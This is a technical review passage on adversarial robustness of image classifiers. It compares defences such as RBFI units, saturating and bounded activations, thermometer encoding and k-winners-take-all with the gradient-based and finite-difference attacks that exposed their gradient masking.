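The 2018 report doesn't specify which gradients its attacks used. Agrawal and colleagues give the same FGSM and iterated FGSM results, to the second decimal place, and label them as coming from attacks with the true gradient. They then reran the attacks with the substitute gradient, still at ε = 0.3.

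| Attack on the RBFI/MWD network | True gradient | Substitute gradient |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.90% | 85.88% |
| Iterated FGSM, 10 steps | 93.27% | 78.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 100 restarts | 92.30% | 90.70% |

Changing the gradient raised the error rate under iterated FGSM from 6.7% to 21.1%, so the original results had substantially overstated the network's robust accuracy.

PGD was still less effective than a single FGSM step with the substitute gradient, so this version also missed many adversarial examples. It did even worse on the ReLU network than in 2018, leaving 81.20% accuracy despite using five times as many restarts. (The two tests used different numbers of images, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.)

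The best available upper bound at ε = 0.3 is therefore 78.92%, from an attack with only ten steps and no random starts. A longer attack that combined sign steps, random starts and the substitute gradient might well lower it. Neither report includes a gradient-free attack or one that transfers adversarial examples from another network.

According to both reports, these networks resist attacks better than ReLU networks trained on adversarial examples. But the PGD-trained networks in that comparison were trained on examples made with the same weak version of PGD. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under a stronger attack, about ten percentage points more than the MWD network kept under iterated FGSM. Their network was convolutional, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the units.

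### What the 2019 paper proves

Agrawal and colleagues also computed lower bounds on robust accuracy, which don't depend on finding a good attack. They start with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, use it to compute the lowest and highest possible output of each first-layer unit, and repeat this for each later layer. If the lowest possible output for the right digit is above the highest possible output for every other digit, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

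This method, called interval propagation, can prove much more than the slope bound because it accounts for where each unit is on its curve. Suppose a pixel differs from a unit's stored value by 1, with u_i = 3. At ε = 0.2, the slope bound allows the unit's output to rise by 0.51. The interval calculation shows that the output can't exceed 0.003, because the attacker can only reduce the difference to 0.8. The flat part of the curve therefore does protect the unit here.

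The paper reports a proven accuracy of more than 80% at ε = 0.2 (above 83% in its abstract), with a clean accuracy of 96.96%. For ε from 0.05 to 0.25, the proven accuracy is higher than the accuracy of the adversarially trained ReLU networks under attack. The text gives no proven accuracy for ε = 0.3, the value used in the main attack results.

The published method appears to contain an error. The unit's output is the smallest of the values exp(−(u_i(x_i − w_i))²), so both ends of its range should be minimums over the inputs. The printed formula takes maximums, which could overstate the lowest possible output and make the proof invalid. This is probably a misprint, because under the printed formula a single input with u_i near 0 would put both ends of the range close to 1, and the calculation could hardly distinguish digits. Still, the figures are proven only if the code used the correct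 formula.

### Beyond MNIST

Both reports tested their units only on MNIST and left convolutional networks to future work. The best evidence from other datasets comes from a simpler unit that also uses the largest coordinate difference. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, removed the exponential and the scale factors, leaving

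max_i |x_i − w_i| + b

where b is an adjustable constant. If every input changes by at most ε, so does the output. This remains true however many layers the network has, whereas the slope bound for RBFI units grows with each layer. As with nearest-centre classifiers, the label therefore can't change while ε is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. Checking this requires only one ordinary run of the network.

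This unit resists adversarial examples because it never adds up changes across inputs. Its resistance can't come from a curved response, because the unit is piecewise linear. It is a special case of maxout in which each of the competing weighted sums has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1.

The unit is still hard to train, because the maximum passes a gradient to only one input. With direct training, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in a pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore began training with a smoother distance, (Σ|x_i − w_i|^p)^(1/p), at p = 8. They gradually raised p to 1,000 and finished with the true maximum.

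Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, found that this smoothing brings back some of the accumulation. A smoothed unit with n inputs can have a slope of up to n^(1/p). At p = 8, the bound on the slope of their whole six-layer CIFAR-10 network is 568 instead of 1, so a large gap between scores early in training guarantees very little. Only 1.62% of training images ended up with a gap above the target set by the original training loss.

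To solve this, they began with cross-entropy, which keeps widening the gap without a fixed target. As p rose, they shifted towards a loss that focuses on the gaps of correctly classified images. This raised proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.30% to 40.06% with the same architecture.

The table gives results for networks made entirely of these units. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results come from the improved training method, and the results for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, come from the original method.

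| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.56% | 94.73% | 93.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 87.91% | 79.64% | 77.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% |

The proof and the attack together show that robust accuracy on MNIST is between 93.20% and 94.73%. A better attack could lower the upper figure by at most about 1.5 points. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the RBFI units at the same budget.

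Limiting a network's slope is not enough to get such results. Zhang and colleagues compare their networks with GroupSort, which also limits the overall slope but still uses weighted sums. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, GroupSort had a clean accuracy of 97.0% but a proven accuracy of only 2.0%.

Networks of these units are much less accurate on clean photographs. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 54.30% for a network of these units. Its accuracy under PGD was also slightly higher, at 45.8%, but that robustness was not proven. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the original 2021 design had a proven accuracy of only 16.31% at ε = 1/255, even with two conventional layers added on top.

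Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of these units can store every training image and give each input the class of the nearest one, so limited expressive power doesn't explain the low accuracy on the training images. In CIFAR-10, images of different classes are far enough apart for this network to classify every training image correctly under perturbations of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. The proof doesn't cover new images, whose nearest training image may belong to a different class.

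Later designs combine the largest difference with other ways of ranking inputs. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduces SortNet, which includes both GroupSort and the largest-difference networks as special cases. In the paper's experiments, SortNet had higher proven accuracy than earlier networks with limited slopes, across several datasets and perturbation budgets.

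## Saturating activations

A sigmoid unit, whose output is 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a weighted sum z, saturates when z is far from 0. If z is 20, lowering it by 1 changes the output by less than four billionths. A network of saturated units might therefore seem safe from small perturbations, since each layer would pass on almost none of the change it received.

This protection ends when a perturbation pushes the unit across its threshold. The unit in the earlier example has 784 inputs and absolute weights that add up to 78.4. Suppose its weighted sum is 20 for one image. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε can lower the sum by 78.4ε, so the unit crosses its threshold when ε passes 0.255. The table compares this unit with a copy whose weights, and any constant added to the sum, are three times as large.

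| ε | Sum, original unit | Output | Sum, tripled weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.000 | 60 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 1.000 | 36.5 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.987 | 13.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 1.2 | 0.769 |
| 0.3 | −3.5 | 0.029 | −10.6 | 0.00003 |

Tripling the weights pushes the unit much deeper into saturation, but it still crosses the threshold at the same ε. Fontana (2021) similarly argues in *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* that if a unit's positive weights have a large sum, a perturbation worth 30% of that sum can move the unit from one flat region to the other. Saturation protects a unit only if z is large compared with the total weight, and training can saturate a unit without meeting that condition.

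### Networks trained to saturate

The best-known attempt to use saturation as a defence, *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017), was inspired by neuroscience. Neurons receive signals through branches called dendrites. Voltages add up roughly linearly as they spread passively along a dendrite, but active ion channels disrupt this, so only about 10 to 100 inputs can add up linearly. Many parts of the dendritic tree are far above or far below their threshold. Nayebi and Ganguli suggested that this switch-like behaviour might explain why tiny perturbations don't fool people.

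They kept artificial units that compute weighted sums over all their inputs, rather than trying to copy dendrites directly. During training, a penalty pushed those sums into the flat parts of the activation function. Goroshin and LeCun had designed the penalty in 2013 for autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. It measures how far each unit's sum is from the nearest point where the activation has zero slope.

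A ReLU is flat below 0, so its penalty is max(0, z), which pushes the unit's output toward 0. A sigmoid is never flat, so Nayebi and Ganguli penalised its slope instead, which falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to about 0.0025 at z = 6. They applied the penalty to every layer, including the scores that enter the softmax.

The networks trained well only if the penalty's weight in the training loss started at zero and grew gradually. It rose to 1.74 in steps of 0.001 for the sigmoid network, and to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the fully connected ReLU network. The need for this schedule fits the 2014 prediction that less linear networks are harder to train.

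The table shows results on MNIST, with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The adversarially trained networks learned from a mix of clean images and FGSM examples.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Ordinary | 97.6% | 0% |
| Sigmoid | Adversarial | 92.27% | 81.71% |
| Sigmoid | Saturated | 97.01% | 94.43% |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.41% |
| ReLU | Adversarial | 92.29% | 91.04% |
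| ReLU | Saturated | 95.24% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 99.35% | 5.62% |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 99.32% | 83.83% |
| Convolutional | Saturated | 99.33% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks did better than the adversarially trained ones on both measures, although they were not trained on adversarial examples. The main drawback was that the ReLU network lost almost three points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training.

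Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks that aimed for a particular wrong digit. With the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step size, they usually fooled an ordinary network in fewer than ten steps. In several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they could not fool the saturated network even after 30 million steps. They then ran up to 1,000 steps of L-BFGS, starting from the image of each digit that the network classified correctly with the least confidence. This always worked on the ordinary network, usually within one or two steps, but failed in most cases on the saturated one. When they started from the most confident images instead, L-BFGS fooled the saturated network in only five cases.

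The equations for these attacks put no limit on the size of the perturbation. An attack without such a limit should always succeed, so its failure after 30 million steps suggests a problem with the search.

### Why the networks seemed robust

Nayebi and Ganguli offered several explanations for the apparent robustness. For one of them, they moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and recorded how the output changed. The saturated network's output stayed almost constant for long stretches and then switched abruptly, while the ordinary network's changed more smoothly. They thought the flat stretches would make it hard for an attacker to find a change to the image that would switch the output. But the steepened classifier in the earlier thought experiment also has long flat stretches and an abrupt switch, and it is exactly as easy to fool as the original.

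Another explanation was that most weights in the saturated networks were close to zero and a few were very large. This could help a linear classifier, because concentrated weights have a smaller absolute sum for the same Euclidean length. For instance, 784 weights of 1/28 and 49 weights of 1/7 both have length 1, but their absolute values add up to 28 and 7. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε could therefore change the classifier's output by up to 28ε with the first set of weights, but only 7ε with the second.

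Nayebi and Ganguli tested this idea with random weight vectors in a linear problem. Drawing the weights from a saturated network's distribution instead of an ordinary network's raised the smallest fooling perturbation by up to 300%, relative to the strength of the input. However, the input in this test was one of the weight vectors, so it became more concentrated too, unlike real digits, which don't change to match a network's weights.

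### An attack that left the images unchanged

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, found a simpler explanation. They trained their own fully connected sigmoid and ReLU networks with the saturation penalty and examined the gradients FGSM used. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network and may have been rounding errors.

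For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the loss gradient was zero, so FGSM returned the original image. The network's accuracy was 96.6% under attack, compared with 97.2% on clean images, but the attack had altered only about one image in fifty. It succeeded on 62% of the images it altered.

A calculation for one sigmoid unit shows how a gradient can disappear. Suppose the unit's weighted sum is 20 and the computer works in single precision, the 32-bit format that most neural-network software uses by default. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Since e^(−20) is only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, the computer rounds 1 + e^(−20) to 1, and the unit's output is exactly 1. It then computes the slope from the output as

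σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0

The true slope is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision can store, but the computed slope is 0 because the computer rounds the output to 1 before subtracting it from 1. At z = −20, where the true slope is the same, the computed slope is correct because the output is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and single-precision numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

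Cutting the gain, the factor that multiplies the sum before it enters the sigmoid, to a tenth makes the sigmoid's input 2, its output 0.881, and its slope 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.105. (The slope with respect to the original sum is a tenth of this, but FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.) The direction that lowers the unit's output hasn't changed, but the computer can now calculate it.

Brendel and Bethge attacked the saturated sigmoid network by reducing the gain of the sigmoids in a copy of it, computing the FGSM perturbation on that copy, and testing the resulting image on the original network. FGSM worked well with gains below about a thousandth. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the scores entering it.

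| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ordinary gradient | FGSM, stable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

A single step with a usable gradient was therefore enough to fool both networks on almost every image. Like the original networks, the replicas had weights concentrated in a few large values, so this property gave them little protection.

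Brendel and Bethge acknowledged that, without the original code, they couldn't be certain the same attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. Their saturated ReLU network differed from the original in at least one way, with a clean accuracy of 98.1% rather than 95.24%. They also didn't test a convolutional network, the type with the best result in the original paper, or repeat the iterative attacks. But those attacks also relied on gradients, and taking more steps doesn't help much if each one follows a gradient produced by rounding error.

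### The same fault in ordinary networks

A network's gradient can vanish even without a penalty that encourages saturation. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained standard image classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy and has only two classes, so many of the networks became extremely confident. For one ambiguous mark, a ResNet-20 produced scores of 49.2 and −48.6, so the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0 and the gradient was zero.

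They attacked two ResNet-20 networks with the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, first with the cross-entropy loss and then with a loss based on the difference between the two scores. One network was trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other was also trained on artificial ambiguous marks. Every attack started from a clearly blank or filled bubble.

| Training images | Loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 1 |
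|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear only | Score difference | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

The accuracies at ε = 1 show that the cross-entropy attack was failing. But the network trained on clear bubbles also withstood the better attack at small ε. An attack that relies on a vanishing gradient therefore can't measure a network's robustness, but the network may still be robust.

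Tramèr and colleagues suspected a similar fault in one of the defences they examined. Its designers had presented its falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. It should have been much lower, because a budget that large lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey. The defence's loss applied an extra logarithm, which Tramèr and colleagues thought had made the gradient numerically unstable.

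### Bounded ReLU

An ordinary ReLU saturates only on one side, since its output can grow without limit. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed capping it to stop perturbations from growing as they pass through the layers. Their bounded ReLU is

min(max(z, 0), t)

with the cap t set to 1. They combined it with Gaussian data augmentation, which trains the network on copies of each image with random noise added. They used ten noisy copies per image, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

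They argue that the cap makes a network more stable because no perturbation, however large, can change a capped output by more than t. This is true, but it doesn't stop the label from changing. If two outputs are 1 and 0, the bound still allows an attacker to swap them. An ordinary softmax network has the same kind of guarantee, because its probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

The cap had mixed results in experiments. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it raised the accuracy of a simple convolutional network under FGSM from 73.88% to 87.74%. In a network with a skip connection, it lowered accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51%.

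Adding noise during training seemed to help more than bounding the ReLU. Zantedeschi and colleagues increased the FGSM perturbation until each prediction changed, then measured its size relative to the image. It averaged 0.202 for the undefended network, 0.440 with noise and ordinary ReLU, and 0.471 with noise and bounded ReLU. But with both defences, the loss was about three times as sensitive to small changes as with noise alone.

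All the attacks that had access to the defended network were variants of FGSM. Zantedeschi and colleagues used the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack only to make adversarial examples on another network and transfer them to the defended one.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran their attack unmodified, directly on the defended network. They couldn't obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. They targeted a randomly chosen wrong label for each of the first 1,000 test images, and the attack succeeded every time. The table shows the average Euclidean length of the perturbations.

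| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

On its own, the cap increased the length by about 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. Combined with noise, it made almost no difference. The full defence raised the root-mean-square change per pixel on MNIST from about 0.073 to 0.092, a real but small improvement. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases the distance by much more.

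Bounded ReLU failed for a different reason from the saturated networks. Its cap barely moved the adversarial examples, and the standard attack could still find them by following the gradients.

### Other bounded activations

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also tests saturating activations, in a large ImageNet classifier that already had some resistance from training on one-step adversarial examples. Replacing ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) reduced accuracy by about 2% to 3% on clean images and 10% to 20% on one-step examples. Capping ReLU at 6 kept clean accuracy within 1% of the original and reduced accuracy on one-step examples by a few percent. Both changes improved accuracy on some iterative attacks, so the results don't clearly favour either saturation or ReLU.

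Tanh did better in *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020), which penalises the weights of a network's last layer. Among four activations, including ReLU, tanh gave the highest accuracy under PGD (40 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10), and clean accuracy was almost the same for all four. But standard PGD can stall when tanh units saturate, so this comparison alone can't show that the tanh networks had fewer adversarial examples.

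*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) examines bounded functions placed just before the softmax. Adding tanh there keeps the scores small but doesn't improve robustness, because the values entering the tanh can still become very large. A new bounded function, which keeps both its inputs and its outputs small, did improve measured robustness. The tanh result agrees with the example of the tripled weights, where bounding a unit's output didn't limit the size of the sum that produced it.

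Bounded functions at the output can produce much larger effects, but these are hard to believe. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tests sigmoid and tanh in the output layer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Sigmoid output | Tanh output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.75% | 0.12% | 0.38% |
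| BIM | 34.20% | 0.05% | 0.19% |

BIM was more than three times as successful as FGSM on the ordinary network, but only about half as successful as FGSM on the modified networks. An iterative attack doing worse than a single-step one is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues describe. An attack on the values entering the output functions would be a better test.

A tent activation goes further than a cap by returning to zero for large inputs, much like Zhao and Griffin's triangular mReLU. *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) argues that sigmoid and tanh are not restrictive enough because they still respond strongly to inputs far from the training data. It reports the best overall results at the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against six attacks with full access to the network. But a tent's slope is zero outside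 its range, so those attacks could have lacked useful gradients, as attacks on saturated units can.

Proofs can avoid this uncertainty. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduces CROWN, a method that bounds each activation curve above and below with linear or quadratic functions. It uses these bounds to calculate a perturbation size below which the predicted label can't change, and it works for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU.

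Fontana tried to correct the weakness in the original saturation defence by limiting the weights. In his networks, each unit's positive weights add up to 1, and the absolute values of its negative weights add up to at most 1. Changing every input to a unit by ε therefore changes its weighted sum by at most 2ε. Training can't saturate a unit simply by enlarging its weights, and if the sum is far from the threshold, only a large change to the unit's inputs can move it across.

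Fontana also used steep sigmoids and trained the units to respond to combinations of inputs that tend to occur together. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 96.4%. At ε = 0.25, the network's accuracy was 76.9% under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while an ordinary network's was only 0.2% under FGSM. PGD was the stronger attack at every ε, as expected when gradients are useful. At ε = 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 56.9%, well below the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Fontana didn't design an attack for his network or test it on other datasets, so its true robust accuracy could be lower.

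## Discontinuous inputs and activations

A saturated unit's output changes continuously, even where it changes steeply. Some designers built networks with jumps, where an arbitrarily small change to the input can change the output by a large amount. Jumps can make gradients undefined or misleading, so an attack that follows the gradient may fail even when there are adversarial examples nearby.

### A separate weight for each level of brightness

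Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed replacing each pixel value with a list of 0s and 1s before it reaches the network. Goodfellow was one of the designers, and the aim was to break the linearity that he and his colleagues had blamed in 2014. With l levels, entry k of a pixel's code is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 has the code 1111110000, because it is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not above 0.7. As the pixel gets brighter, the 1s extend further to the right, like the liquid rising in a thermometer.

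An ordinary first-layer unit multiplies the pixel's value by a single weight, so brightening the pixel from 0.2 to 0.3 has the same effect as brightening it from 0.8 to 0.9. With the code, the unit has ten weights for the same pixel and adds the weights whose entries are 1. Suppose entry 4 has a weight of 1, entry 7 a weight of −1, and the others a weight of 0.

| Pixel value | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
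|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1100000000 | 1111000000 | 1111110000 | 1111111000 | 1111111110 |
| Contribution to the sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pixel now contributes only when it is mid-grey, which no single weight could achieve. The weight on each entry sets the size of the jump at that entry's threshold, so the layer can represent any step function with those thresholds. The layer still computes a weighted sum of the code's entries, and gradient descent can train it as usual.

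Small changes can still add up across pixels. At ε = 0.031, an attacker can't change the code of a pixel at 0.66, because the nearest thresholds are 0.6 and 0.7. But a pixel at 0.69 can cross 0.7, which changes the code as much as a much larger change would. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, brightening all of them by 0.031 pushes about 28% over a threshold. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 colour values, that switches on about 860 entries in the code. If each entry counts as 0.1, the average change is 0.028 per value, almost as much as the attacker could change the original pixels.

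### Attacks on thermometer encoding

The code has no useful gradient with respect to the pixels, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), that searches over the codes instead. They also used seven steps of LS-PGA to make examples for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the encoded network's accuracy under LS-PGA was 50% without adversarial training and 80% with it.

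Athalye and colleagues found a warning sign in the designers' results. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, which had full access to the encoded network, reduced it only to 80%.

They attacked the network with BPDA, replacing each entry of the code with a ramp that is 0 up to the entry's threshold and then rises with a slope of 1. (The paper recovers the code by rounding the ramps down, which would turn almost every entry into 0. Rounding up gives the right code, so rounding down is probably a misprint.) The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

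| Network | Under LS-PGA | Under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoded network kept only 1% accuracy even at half the budget. With adversarial training, it was still considerably less robust than an adversarially trained network without the code. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, LS-PGA, which is comparatively weak, so the network had not learned to withstand stronger attacks. An encoded network trained on BPDA examples might have done as well as the ordinary one. The 17-point gap therefore doesn't show that the code itself is harmful, though these results give no evidence that it helps.

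BPDA relies on an approximate gradient chosen specifically for thermometer encoding. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked the encoding without knowing that the network used it, in *Stochastic Substitute Training*. Their attacker can submit images and see the network's scores, but nothing else. They added random noise of various strengths to the images they wanted to attack, recorded the network's scores for the noisy copies, and trained an ordinary differentiable network to reproduce those scores. From the noisy copies, this substitute learned how the scores change around each image. They then used the substitute to make adversarial examples and tested them on the real network.

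They report that small perturbations fooled the encoded CIFAR-10 network. Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation it can find instead of using a fixed limit on perturbation size, so the result isn't directly comparable with the accuracies in the table. It still confirms, with a different method, that adversarial examples existed close to the images.

Another of the 2018 defences included five image transformations. One of them rounded each pixel to fewer levels, which is a simpler way to put jumps in the input. The strongest of the five kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the designers' own attacks, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero at the smallest perturbation budget the designers had considered.

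### Keeping only the largest values

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) makes every layer of the network discontinuous with an activation function called k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The designer chooses the sparsity ratio γ, the fraction of values to keep, so a layer with 1,000 units and γ = 0.1 keeps its 100 largest values.

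A layer with five units and k = 2 shows how the jumps arise. Suppose a small change to the image raises unit 3 by 0.02.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Value after | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.52 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Weight in the next layer | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before the change, units 1 and 2 are the winners, and the next layer receives 2.00 + 3 × 1.51 = 6.53. After the change, unit 3 replaces unit 2, and the next layer receives 2.00 − 3 × 1.52 = −2.56. With ReLU, the first four units would be active both times, and the sum would fall from 2.23 to 2.17.

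This jump doesn't show up in the gradient, because unit 3 starts below the cutoff, where its slope is zero and a small change to it appears to have no effect. The jump is roughly the value at the cutoff, 1.5, times the difference between the two weights, 6. A smaller γ raises the cutoff, which tends to make the jumps larger.

As long as the winners stay the same, a k-WTA network is a linear function of the image, as a ReLU network is while its active units stay the same. But the linear pieces of a k-WTA network don't join at their edges the way those of a ReLU network do. Xiao and colleagues proved that these edges are densely packed when the layer is wide and has random weights. Almost any change to the image above a certain size then changes the set of winners, and this size shrinks as the layer gets wider. The exception is multiplying every pixel by the same positive factor, which doesn't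 change the ranking of the units if they have no biases.

Changing the weights can also swap winners, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this rarely disrupts training, because a small weight update swaps winners for only a few images and the training loss averages over all of them. They also prove that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, different training images are likely to have completely different winners. The network could then adjust its output for one image with almost no effect on the others.

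The 2014 trade-off predicts that such a nonlinear network should be hard to train, and this was only partly true. Training converged slowly when γ was 0.2 or less, so the researchers started with a larger γ and reduced it in small steps, training for two passes through the data after each reduction.

### The claims for k-WTA

Xiao and colleagues asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their stated aim was to make them hard to find, and they did not claim to have removed them.

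They tested k-WTA in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, at ε = 0.047. The table compares ReLU with k-WTA at γ = 0.1. Each robust accuracy is the lowest reported across five attacks.

| Dataset | Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, robust | k-WTA, clean | k-WTA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
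| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 10.2% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 84.2% | 42.7% | 79.9% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 84.7% | 47.4% | 81.6% | 58.3% |

On these figures, k-WTA lowered clean accuracy by two to five points and raised robust accuracy by 5 to 14 points. Each robust accuracy is the lowest, or close to the lowest, under any single attack. Counting only the images classified correctly under all five attacks could have given lower figures.

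Xiao and colleagues knew that BPDA had broken earlier defences, but they expected k-WTA to withstand it. They knew of no smooth function that approximates k-WTA well, and they argued that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer. They also checked whether adversarial examples transferred from another network did more damage than direct gradient attacks, which is one of the usual warning signs. The transferred examples did less damage, even when the other network was an independently trained copy of the target.

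### Looking past the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues did not find the transfer test reassuring. Two networks with the same design can develop quite different internal representations if they start from different random weights, so adversarial examples for one often fail on the other. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, which means such attacks can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy much below 50%.

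The original evaluation included no attack that searches using only the target network's outputs. The gradient attacks ran for just 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and the evaluation did not include a plot of accuracy against perturbation size, which might have revealed masking. Two of the attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, minimise the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the largest change to any pixel. They should have been much less effective than PGD under a per-pixel limit, but the results were often close. On the adversarially trained ReLU network for CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner did better than PGD, leaving 43.6% accuracy where PGD left 46.3%.

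Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps on the designers' own CIFAR-10 networks. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score as they moved away from a clean image in a random direction. Even within a change of 0.1%, the gap repeatedly stayed almost constant and then jumped. The gradient was accurate on each plateau, but it gave no information about the level after the next jump.

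An attacker can get a more useful direction by comparing the loss at points further apart. Suppose the loss rises in steps of 0.1 for every 0.01 increase in a pixel's brightness and is flat between steps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, but brightening the pixel by 0.03 gives a loss 0.6 higher than darkening it by 0.03, so the attacker should brighten it.

Tramèr and colleagues applied this idea to whole images. At each of 100 steps, they drew 20,000 random perturbations in opposite pairs, with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 8/255, and used them to estimate the average direction in which the loss rises. Attacking one image therefore took about two million runs of the network. Their printed formula averages gradients, which would ignore the jumps, but in the text they describe estimating the slope from differences in the network's output.

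| k-WTA network on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy originally claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | about 50% | 0.16% |

They did not retest the SVHN networks, whose claimed accuracies were measured with the same attacks and are probably inflated too. They also left open whether a smooth approximation of k-WTA would work, so their result doesn't settle whether Xiao and colleagues were right about BPDA. Another untested idea was to make adversarial examples on a network with a larger γ, whose output is less jagged, and transfer them to the original network.

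### The boundary stays close

Rounding an undefended network's final scores very finely would make a basic gradient attack fail, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. But almost every image would keep its label, so almost every adversarial example would still work. Steepening the scores had much the same effect in the earlier thought experiment.

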